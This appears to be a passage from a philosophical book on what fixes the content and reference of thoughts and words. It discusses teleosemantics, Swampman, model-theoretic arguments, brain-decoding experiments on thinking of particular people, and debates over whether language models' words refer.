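A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the usual account in this debate, this is because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping, not by thumping. A heart too damaged to pump still has this function. Something with a function can therefore work properly or go wrong even if nobody intended it to do anything. Functions may also help with Kripke's objection that dispositions can't distinguish mistakes from correct answers, because what a thing is for can differ from what it is disposed to do.

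*Teleosemantics* is the view that functions of this kind give mental states their content. Roughly, a state represents what evolution, or a similar process such as learning, selected it to indicate. Philosophers usually test the view on a frog. When something small and dark moves past its eyes, a state in its visual system makes it shoot out its tongue. A fly will cause this state, and so might a pellet from an air gun, as Bergman notes. Whether the frog is then mistaken depends on what the state represents:

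| What the state represents | Fly | Edible beetle | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Frog food | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| A small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Suppose all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond are flies. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally good for its ancestors. Fodor concluded that the frog's history doesn't determine whether its visual system is for detecting flies or small, dark, moving things.

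Defenders of teleosemantics reply that although hearts always pump and thump together, only the pumping helped animals survive. This works for hearts, but the philosopher Karen Neander showed that it isn't enough for frogs. Ancestral frogs got food by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the flies' appearance and their food value helped explain why the detection mechanism spread.

The American philosopher R. G. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. The frog's tongue and stomach benefited from past snaps only when there was food where the tongue landed, so on her view the state represents frog food. But snapping at a fly didn't help if the fly was infected or a crow was nearby. Critics argue that by the same reasoning the state would represent something like *uninfected food with no crow nearby*, which is hard to believe.

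Paul Pietroski made a related objection with an imaginary species called the kimu. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents a place with fewer snorf. But a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and it may never have seen a snorf, so it seems more natural to say that the state represents red.

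Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. A frog's visual system can't respond to food value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. It responds to small, dark, moving things, so the state represents those. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore not mistaken about what it sees, but a frog with a certain kind of brain damage is mistaken when it snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Neander answers the distality problem by arguing that the visual system responds to the image on the retina as a means of responding to the thing outside, and not the other way round.

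Neander's theory fits better with how scientists explain vision, since they usually suppose that the brain represents how things look before it represents anything hidden, such as food value. The British philosopher David Papineau suggests that there may be no fact about which of these things a frog represents, because frogs don't have separate beliefs and desires as people do. That is easy to accept about frogs, but it would be much harder to accept that there was no fact about whether Ruth was worried about a man or about anything that looked like one.

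Millikan's work suggests how functions could connect a thought with a particular person. Evolution may have given people a mechanism for recognising individual faces, and that mechanism can acquire the more specific purpose of recognising one person. After Tuesday, Ruth's mechanism would have the purpose of recognising Daniel. If she later passed Simon in the street and thought, "There he is," the mechanism would have failed at that purpose, although nothing inside her would show it.

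It is far less clear how functions could explain thoughts about quarks, democracy or tomorrow. Tomorrow can't have caused anyone's thought about it, and quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor gained anything by detecting them in one place rather than another. Defenders of teleosemantics usually answer that people build such thoughts out of simpler ones. This may be true, but nobody has shown in detail how.

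### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson described an imaginary case that became the best-known objection to theories on which content depends on history. Particles in a swamp happen to form an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics his brain states have no functions and no content. Davidson had a different theory, but he accepted that Swampman would have no thoughts.

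Many philosophers find this incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues who favoured scientific explanations of content said the Swampman problem was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

Suppose a duplicate of Ruth forms in a swamp on Thursday. Hardly anyone would say she was worried about Daniel, since she has had no contact with him or with anyone who knows him. But on the standard version of teleosemantics, she can't think about anything else either. If she looked at a red flower, it would presumably seem to her that something red was in front of her, and this seeming would already have content.

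Dretske denied that such a duplicate would have any conscious experience, because he thought experience was a kind of representation that depends on history. He also compared Swampman to a car. Suppose a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of Dretske's old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level of fuel. Even though we might want to call the gauge broken, Dretske thought it wasn't failing to do anything it was supposed to do, since nobody made it to measure fuel.

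Millikan and Neander argue that our reactions to Swampman prove little, because ordinary people aren't experts on the hidden nature of aboutness. People in 1750 would have called XYZ "water", and on Putnam's view they would have been wrong. Similarly, if aboutness depends on history, Swampman lacks it however much he seems to have it. This reply is reasonable if teleosemantics explains the thoughts of real creatures better than its rivals do. But philosophers still disagree about what teleosemantics implies for frogs, so its defenders aren't yet justified in dismissing such a strong reaction.

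### The structure of five spoons

The dots on a railway map look nothing like stations, but they are in the same order as the stations on the line. Perhaps a system of mental states similarly represents whatever shares its pattern of relations. They share a pattern if we can match each state with one thing, so that a relation R holds between two states exactly when a relation S holds between the two matching things. Mathematicians call such a match an *isomorphism*. This view avoids some problems of the resemblance view, because the states don't have to look like what they represent.

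But shared patterns are too easy to find. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world outside our experience. The mathematician Max Newman objected a year later that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Suppose a railway line has five stations. Any five things, such as the spoons in a drawer, can be listed in any order, and if we call each one "linked" to the next on the list, they have the same structure as the line. So if we know only that *some* relation among a group of things has a certain structure, we know no more than how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, saying he hadn't really meant that we know only structure.

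A defender of structure can exclude the spoons by allowing only real physical relations, or the ones Lewis called natural. But a different country may also have a railway line with five stations, and the map would fit both lines equally well, although it is a map of only one.

### Three people and a cough

A similar argument applies to a whole language. Suppose a language has three names, "Ruth", "Daniel" and "Simon", and one predicate, "has a cough". Only Daniel has a cough. We change what the names refer to, so that "Ruth" refers to Daniel, "Daniel" to Simon and "Simon" to Ruth. We change the predicate in the same way, so that it is true only of Simon instead of only of Daniel.

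| Sentence | Usual reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruth has a cough" | False: it is about Ruth | False: it is about Daniel, and the predicate is true only of Simon |
| "Daniel has a cough" | True: it is about Daniel | True: it is about Simon |
| "Simon has a cough" | False: it is about Simon | False: it is about Ruth |

Each sentence keeps its truth value. Let π be the rule that replaces Ruth with Daniel, Daniel with Simon, and Simon with Ruth. A name that used to refer to a person *a* now refers to π(*a*), and a predicate is now true of π(*a*) exactly when it used to be true of *a*. The predicate is therefore true of the name's new referent exactly when it was true of the old one.

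We can add a predicate for a relation, such as "is worried about". If it used to hold only between Ruth and Daniel, it now holds only between Daniel and Simon. "Ruth is worried about Daniel" is still true, because "Ruth" now refers to Daniel and "Daniel" refers to Simon. Sentences with "not", "and" or "someone" keep their truth values too, because the whole pattern stays the same. In *Model-theory v. fictionalism*, Button states the general theorem that any nontrivial theory true under one reading is also true under a rearranged reading that uses the same objects.

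Quine called rules like π *proxy functions*. In one of his examples, the rule replaces each object with everything in the universe except that object. "Daniel" then refers to the whole universe apart from Daniel, and "has a cough" is true of anything that is the whole universe apart from one person with a cough. Ruth would say the same things on the same occasions under either reading. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which reading is correct.

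Someone might hope to exclude the strange readings by considering what would be true in other possible situations. In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam showed that this doesn't help. He gave the words in "A cat is on a mat" a new reading that varies with the situation:

- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words have their usual reference.
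- If no cat is on a mat, the words refer to things, such as quarks, that make the sentence false.

The sentence is true in exactly the same situations as before, but in the actual world, where there are cherries on trees, it is about cherries.

### Whether causes are "just more theory"

Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he used this result to argue against *metaphysical realism*, as PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains. Metaphysical realism is roughly the view that our words correspond to a world that is the way it is regardless of how we think about it.

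Most people will object that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that this was *just more theory*. Suppose we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to the animals that cause us to use it" to everything else we believe. A rearranged reading can make this sentence true too, because it can also change what "refers", "animals" and "cause" apply to.

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis agreed that Putnam had refuted one theory of reference, which he called *global descriptivism*. On that theory, all our words get their reference together, from whatever reading makes our beliefs as a whole true. Someone who thinks that causes constrain reference holds a different theory, on which the causes themselves constrain it, whether or not anyone states that they do. On this view, if cherries don't cause our uses of "cat" in the right way, a reading on which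 the word refers to cherries is wrong, even if it makes every sentence we believe true.

This reply is convincing. Putnam thought it left it a mystery why causation, rather than some other relation, should connect words with things. It is fair to ask for an explanation, but the lack of one wouldn't show that causation fails to connect them.

Schweizer, in *External Reference and Residual Magic*, accuses Putnam himself of relying on magic when he says that contact with water gives the word "water" its reference. A causal chain runs from the liquid, through its shimmering surface and the light, to the retina, and the liquid contains many chemicals besides H2O. Schweizer asks how a brain inside a skull could select the right link in this chain and the right feature of that link. The brain doesn't have to select anything if the causal facts alone determine that the word refers to the liquid.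 But Schweizer is right that "whatever causes the word" doesn't identify one thing. Lewis's reply to Putnam needs a more specific causal relation that does identify one thing, and Fodor, Millikan and Neander offer rival theories of what that relation is.

### Shea's combination

Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), brings together causes, functions and structure, and adds a requirement about how a creature uses its states. The philosopher Frances Egan sets out the main conditions in a review. In simplified form, an inner state represents something if:

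1. The system has a *task function*. It reliably brings about a certain result in varied circumstances, and a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised this behaviour.
2. The state has an *exploitable relation* to features of the surroundings that matter for the task. It may be correlated with them, or belong to a set of states that shares their structure.
3. The system processes the state by definite steps, and this processing is crucial to performing the task.

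One of Shea's examples is the *place cells* in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the pattern of activity matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. The rat apparently uses this match to plan routes. Someone could also match the cells with spoons in a drawer, but that match plays no part in getting the rat to its food. This is a good answer to Newman, because how the rat uses the structure helps determine what the structure represents.

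Shea still requires some history, but much less than Millikan does. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (machine learning) that, on his view, Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it once he starts to interact with his surroundings and learn from the results. This is easier to believe than that he could live for years without a thought, but it is still odd that he can't see a tree as a tree in his first minute.

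Egan objects that saying the cells represent places may add nothing if the match between cells and places, together with the way the rat's brain processes the cells' activity, already explains how the rat finds its food. Shea answers that content explains success and failure. The rat reaches the food because it represents the route correctly, and gets lost when it doesn't. This is an advantage when the same explanation covers many routes and rats. But in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan also doubts that any informational or teleological theory proposed so far gives states content as precise as we normally take thoughts to have.

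Shea developed his account for processes such as route-finding and the early stages of vision, not for conscious thoughts like Ruth's. To extend it to her, we would need a task whose success depends on her thinking of Daniel rather than Simon. Keeping track of people is a plausible one. If she met Simon next week and asked whether his cough was better, she would fail at it, however much he looked like the man on the train.

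## What brain recordings reveal about whom a person is thinking of

Neuroscientists have recorded brain cells that respond to one celebrity and to hardly anyone else, and patients have used such cells to bring a chosen person's picture onto a screen. These experiments look like direct evidence against Wittgenstein's remark. If researchers can tell from a few fine wires that a patient is thinking of Marilyn Monroe, it seems that God could have seen it too.

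### Cells that respond to one person

Before operating on someone with epilepsy that drugs don't control, surgeons may implant electrodes deep in the brain for a week or more to find out where the seizures start. Researchers can use the same electrodes to record from nearby cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) did this with eight patients, recording from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In a first session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, including some chosen after interviewing the patient. In later sessions, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing whose picture had produced a response.

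Researchers recorded from 993 units, each a single cell or a small group of cells whose signals the electrode can't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. One unit responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and to none of 80 other pictures. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other people in that costume.

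Eight of the 132 units responded both to a person and to that person's name. A written name looks nothing like a face, so these units were not just detecting a likeness. *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues, 2014) gives further evidence. The researchers blended pairs of familiar faces into ambiguous pictures and asked ten patients whom they saw. One cell fired more when a patient took a blend to be Whoopi Goldberg than when he took the same blend to be Bob Marley. From the cell's firing alone, a simple classifier predicted his answer in 77 per cent of trials. However, the classifier beat chance for only 23 of the 75 responses the researchers tested this way.

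Some of these cells respond to more than one person. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston unit also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, describes a cell that responded to Oprah Winfrey's face and to her written and spoken name, and, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave a good reason to expect this. They had about half an hour per session and showed fewer than a hundred pictures on average, so if each cell responded to only one person in the world, they would have been very unlikely to show that person's picture.

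Researchers also disagree about what these cells respond to. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, recorded from 3,581 cells in 19 patients and found cells that encoded faces by the visual features they share. Rey, Gori and colleagues, who studied six patients, couldn't use the cells' firing to distinguish different pictures of the same person, which suggests that the cells respond to who the person is. On either account, we would expect a person's perfect double to produce the same response as that person.

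A cell can also fire when the patient isn't consciously thinking of anyone. Medical Xpress (2017) reports a study of 2,735 cells in 21 patients, in which a "Roger Federer cell" could fire even when the patient hadn't noticed Federer's picture in a rapid series of images.

### Bringing up a face by thinking of it

In *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010), Moran Cerf and colleagues tested whether patients could control such cells by thinking. According to Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, Cerf asked each of 12 patients about their interests, such as a favourite band or baseball team, and gathered about 100 pictures to match. He then picked four cells that each responded strongly to a different picture.

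In each trial, the patient briefly saw a target, such as Marilyn Monroe, and then a blend in which the target and one of the other three pictures were equally visible. The researchers asked the patient to make the target clearer by thinking of it. Every tenth of a second, a computer compared the firing of the cells and made one of the pictures more visible. Patients found their own ways of doing the task. Some thought of the picture, while others said the name aloud or looked at one part of the image. They made the target fully visible in 596 of 864 trials (69 per cent). In another 202 trials the other picture became fully visible instead, and in 66 the time ran out.

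This result is remarkable because the patients were deliberately thinking of one person while looking at a picture that was partly of someone else. But the computer had to choose between only two pictures, and the researchers could check its answer because they had told the patient which one to think of.

### How researchers build a decoder

A *decoder* is a program that takes a recording of brain activity and gives a word, a picture or a name. Researchers usually build one as follows:

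1. They record a person's brain activity while she looks at known pictures, reads known words or silently says words that they have given her.
2. They label each recording with the picture or word that went with it.
3. They fit a statistical model that predicts the labels from the recordings.
4. They test the model on recordings that they left out when fitting it, and whose labels they also know.
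5. They apply the model to new recordings.

In *An fMRI Dataset for Concept Representation with Semantic Feature Annotations*, researchers used brain scans to measure activity in 5,000 small blocks of brain tissue. They fitted a model to predict a *word embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning, from this activity. They scored the model by checking whether each prediction was closer to the right word's embedding than to a random word's. The model did better than chance for every participant.

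This is an easy test, because the model only has to choose between two words. But *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* reports that a decoder trained on single words could also distinguish between sentences, even some with similar meanings. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues used brain scans to recover the gist of continuous language, such as stories people were listening to.

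Word embeddings usually come from large collections of text, so these decoders depend on how other people use words as well as on the participant's brain. They are also better at identifying general topics than particular people. Such a decoder might show that Ruth was thinking about illness and a train, but a prediction of "man" or "cough" would fit Daniel and Simon equally well.

### Decoding inner speech

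Other decoders are designed to recover the words a person silently says to herself. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people whose speech was severely impaired by a stroke or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. All four had electrodes in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control speech. Three of them silently said sentences they were given while the researchers used a decoder to try to turn their brain activity into text.

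With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder had error rates of 14, 24 and 33 per cent for the three participants. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the rates ranged from 26 to 54 per cent. These rates are high for everyday use, but the decoder could hardly have got even close to half the words right by luck from such a large vocabulary.

Kunz and colleagues also looked for spontaneous inner speech. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words. The researchers restricted the decoder's output to numbers, and the decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the participants were silently counting. When the researchers asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish, with a few plausible phrases. The researchers chose not to publish these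 phrases because they couldn't be sure the phrases matched what the participants had thought.

Researchers have had more success with people who are trying to speak aloud. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with ALS who used an implant at home for nearly two years and communicated 183,060 sentences. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of them right. Scalp electrodes are far less accurate than implants. *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether the weak results for inner speech come from the decoders or the signal itself.

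A future implant might transcribe Ruth's inner speech without a mistake, but a transcript that read "I hope Daniel has seen a doctor" wouldn't show which Daniel she meant. Zhang, He and colleagues write in *Decoding Inner Speech with an End-to-End Brain-to-Text Neural Interface* that most speech decoders first identify individual speech sounds and then assemble them into sentences. The sounds in "Daniel" are the same whichever Daniel she has in mind.

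Some people use "inner speech" for words that a person imagines saying, but *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech*, a 2026 review, defines it as thinking in pure meanings. Even if a decoder of pure meanings avoided the problem with names, researchers would need another way to find out whom people were thinking of before they could label the recordings used to train it.

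### What the researchers already know

The recording of a patient's brain activity contains brief electrical pulses, not the name "Jennifer Aniston." The researchers call the unit an Aniston unit because it fired when they showed the patient pictures that they knew were of her. They chose some of the pictures after asking him what he liked, which was possible only because he had lived among the same films and celebrities as they had.

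The researchers also rely on what patients tell them. Fried (2021), in *Neurons as will and representation*, describes the value of recording from people "who can declare their thoughts, memories and wishes". The man who used his implant at home judged whether the decoder had got his sentences right, and marked 92 per cent of them as at least mostly correct. In Wittgenstein's example of a man who always guesses what someone is silently saying, the thinker's truthful confession likewise shows that the guess is right.

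A decoder might eventually deserve more trust than a patient's memory. Suppose it has been right in thousands of trials, and a tired patient says he was thinking of Halle Berry a minute ago, but the decoder's output is Aniston. We could reasonably believe the decoder, but only because its output had so often matched what patients said or whom researchers had asked them to think of.

None of this makes the experiments less impressive, since every measuring instrument needs calibrating. A thermometer measures temperature even though someone had to mark its scale. But calibration affects what we can conclude from a recording. Let R be a recording, T a person and S a setting, which includes the patient's past and the people around him. R *indicates* T in S if R rarely occurs in S unless the patient is thinking of T. To *fix* T, R would have to accompany thoughts of T in every possible setting.

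Cerf's patients succeeded often enough to show that the firing of a few cells can indicate, though not perfectly, which of two people a patient is thinking of. This kind of indication is close to Dretske's idea of information, and both depend on background conditions. All of Cerf's trials with a given patient took place in one setting, so they couldn't show that the firing would accompany thoughts of the same person in every other setting.

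A hotel porter is in a similar position when the light for room 12 comes on. He knows Mrs Hale is calling, because he has seen the register. If another guest had taken room 12, the light would have looked the same.

### A celebrity with an unknown double

Suppose that Jennifer Aniston had an identical twin unknown to the public. In one version of the story, Aniston played all her own roles and posed for all her own photographs. In the other, her twin secretly did all this from the start under Aniston's name. A patient who had watched the same programmes and read the same magazines could have exactly the same brain in both versions. When he thought of the actress from *Friends*, the recorded unit would fire in the same way, but he would be thinking of Aniston in the first version and of her twin in the second. So the recording doesn't determine whom he is thinking of.

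The researchers would label the unit "Jennifer Aniston" in both versions, and they might well be right each time. In the second version they, like the patient, would have learned the name from the twin's films and photographs, so they would probably be using it for the twin. Their label would fit the patient's thought because they shared his surroundings. If a recording from the second version reached the researchers in the first, they would say the patient was thinking of Aniston, and they would be wrong, even though the recording would be identical to their own patient's.

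In a 2005 study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, one unit in a patient's brain responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Opera House, so the researchers treated them as a single landmark. The unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera", which supports their decision. But they needed the patient's answers and their own knowledge of the buildings to see that he had mistaken one for the other. The firing alone would also fit a unit that responded to white buildings with curved roofs.

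These experiments record from very few cells. A complete recording would contain much more, and would help to separate Aniston from Lisa Kudrow, or the Opera House from other white buildings. It might even let us predict how the patient would answer any question about the actress he had in mind. But he would give the same answers in both versions, just as Ruth and her double would.

Internalists will say that the patient nevertheless has the same thought in both versions. Brain recordings can't show whether this is right, because externalists also expect the cells to fire the same way in both.

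## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam also described a machine that takes part in typed conversations. The British mathematician Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine can think if a human judge can't tell its messages from a person's. Putnam argued that passing such a test wouldn't show that the machine's words refer to things. His machine can chat about apples and fields, but it has no sense organs and cannot move. It couldn't recognise an apple, and nothing it types leads it to pick one. Putnam saw no more reason to say that its word "apple" refers to apples than to say that the ant's track depicts Churchill.

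A causal chain connects the machine with apples, since its programmers had seen some. Putnam thought this connection was too weak, mainly because the machine would go on talking in the same way if all the apples and fields disappeared. But the same is true of some human talk. An astronomer discussing a distant star that has already burned out would say the same things if it still existed, and she is talking about that star either way.

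### The octopus on the cable

Most machines that can now converse well are *language models*, neural networks that predict text. Engineers split a huge collection of text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a number. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then slightly adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. To answer a question, the trained model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers.

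Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system with only text to learn from cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the *communicative intent* behind it, which is about something outside language. They illustrate the argument with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater cable.
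2. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages.
3. It cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation.
4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send.
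5. A bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help.

The story's prediction about what such a system could do now looks wrong. When Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models usually give sensible advice on such problems. Most of their training is still the prediction of text, but developers also use ratings and questions with marked answers. Bender and Koller could answer that these models therefore no longer learn from text alone, but it is hard to believe that a model learned what people can do with sticks only from the ratings and marked answers.

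Their claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction. Even if the octopus sent A a perfect design for a spear, someone could deny that its word "stick" referred to sticks, because it couldn't pick one out if it saw one. But reference can't require that ability in general, since Putnam couldn't pick out an elm and his word "elm" still referred to elms.

### Luke's message about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, use externalism to answer this kind of doubt. They imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' tracks aren't about anyone. Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false, because the proof was Gödel's. Suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article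 containing the same mistake. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke has had no contact with Peano, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only one belief of any substance about him, which is false. So reference requires none of the things that he lacks.
3. What connects Luke's word with Peano is its history, a chain of speakers like the ones Kripke described.
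4. A model that trains on the same article receives the name with the same history.
5. So if the model continues that history in the right way, its word "Peano" also refers to Peano.

The first premise relies on the same judgement as Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt, and people in surveys disagreed about that story. But anyone who thinks Luke is talking about whoever proved the theorem still thinks that his word refers to someone and that he needed only one sentence to be able to use it.

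The condition in the fifth step is harder to assess. If the wind blew scraps of newspaper together into a sentence containing Peano's name, each word would have the right kind of history, but hardly anyone would say that the sentence made a claim about him. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore ask whether models belong to a community of speakers. They treat models' fairly ordinary conversation as some evidence that models do, but don't claim to have proved it.

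They end with a man named Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. This shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is also a human being who presumably means what he writes, so someone can agree that he refers to Peano and still doubt that models mean anything.

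### Water, oxygen and the intention to defer

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history is generally enough to explain what it refers to. He argues that to explain why one thing is so and not another, we must cite a difference between them. The history of our word "water" involves H2O and not XYZ, which explains why the word refers to H2O and not XYZ. But wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not oxygen. Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water", but replies that chemists vary in what they accept as water. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept water that would be useless in an experiment sensitive to isotopes.

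The objection counts against the idea that history alone creates reference, and it resembles Schweizer's complaint about Putnam. But it is just as much a problem for human speakers. Something makes the English word "water" refer to the liquid, and a child who learns the word doesn't have to establish that reference again. A model might inherit the word's reference in the same way.

Ostertag's other point is more damaging. If models can't intend anything, they can't meet Kripke's condition that whoever receives a name must intend to keep its reference. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he has doubts about both.

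### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models have no such intentions. Their first premise is that what a speaker literally says depends on what she intends. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita has said something false, although her listeners naturally interpret her words in a way that makes them true.

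This is convincing about Sita, but it shows only that an intention outweighs the setting when the two conflict. The setting might still determine a meaning when there is no intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that if someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can, there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal. That is hard to accept. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar case, "kiwi", which can mean a fruit or a bird, and point out that the neighbouring sentences usually show which is meant.

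Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to think about their intentions. On their view, Sita intends "bat" to mean the animal if her concept of the animal is what leads her to say the word. They give several reasons for denying that anything like this happens in a model:

- Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the equipment.
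- The network only processes numbers, which could just as well encode images or proteins.
- Training rewards nothing except predicting tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

The first reason holds only for what goes into the network. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues, who found that the numbers the model BERT computes for an ambiguous word in a sentence cluster by the word's sense. The second reason would also count against people. The electrical pulses in Ruth's auditory nerve aren't labelled as coming from speech, yet she understands what she hears. The third is more serious, but a process can produce abilities other than the one it selects for. Evolution, for example, favoured people who left descendants, but people intend many other things.

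It is also unclear how much an intention to defer requires. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that an implicit intention to follow the community's usage, like a small child's, may be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even implicit deference needs a concept. A reader who learns the name "Peano" acquires a concept of the mathematician, and would need a second one if she later gave the name to her pet aardvark. But if a user tells a current chatbot that her aardvark is called Peano, it will usually keep the animal and the mathematician apart, and will accept correction if it confuses them. This is weaker evidence of an intention to defer than it would be in a child, because the chatbot has learned from so much human conversation, but it makes it far from obvious that the chatbot has no such intention.

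### Lucie's credit score

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend the view that AI systems can refer to things, without relying on intentions. They describe a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, scored her 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network's calculations don't seem to explain it, and the same program could have been trained to assess people's favourite films instead. A more promising explanation is that SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored.

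Cappelen and Dever think that externalism is right about such systems but that philosophers have stated it in terms that fit only humans. Their revised principle for names, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote it, is that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. This resembles Evans's account of "Madagascar".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the view that a name used by a model refers to the dominant source of what the model has received under that name. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the dominant source for that name is a famous boxer, then on this view the name will refer to the boxer even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. They add that effects don't in general represent their causes, so being the dominant cause can't be enough for reference.

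Both objections count against a principle based only on training, but a conversation has a history too. Suppose Ruth types, "Daniel, a man I met on the train, has a bad cough," and a chatbot replies, "Daniel should see a doctor." The training data may mention many Daniels but not this one. If the name in the reply refers to anyone, it refers to the man Ruth met, because the chatbot got the name from her message.

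Now suppose Ruth's double travelled with Simon, who gave his brother's name, so she types the same words to an identical model. The two models could do the same calculations and produce the same reply, but the double would be getting advice about Simon. An engineer who inspected every number in both models would not find out which man either reply was about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar comparison for the opposite purpose. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that a model's output gets its meaning from the training text, somewhat as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that people had written the same training text in a language with English grammar but very different meanings. The model would have had the same weights and output, so they conclude that the model doesn't respond to whether text is intelligible. But the imagined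 text would still be intelligible to its writers. The example changes what the text means, and externalists already accept that a difference in meaning need not involve a difference inside the system.

### Whether words refer or only people do

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalism that Mandelkern and Linzen start from. They hold that people, not words, refer to things, and only because of how people's minds represent the world. They also point out that nearly all the externalist examples are names and words for natural kinds. It is much harder to say what "democracy" would trace back to, or what "here" and "us" refer to when a chatbot produces them.

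Externalists should accept that histories like Peano's don't explain every word. But some cases are less mysterious than Baggio and Murphy suggest. When a chatbot produces "Here is the recipe", the word "here" refers to the text that follows, as it would in a cookbook.

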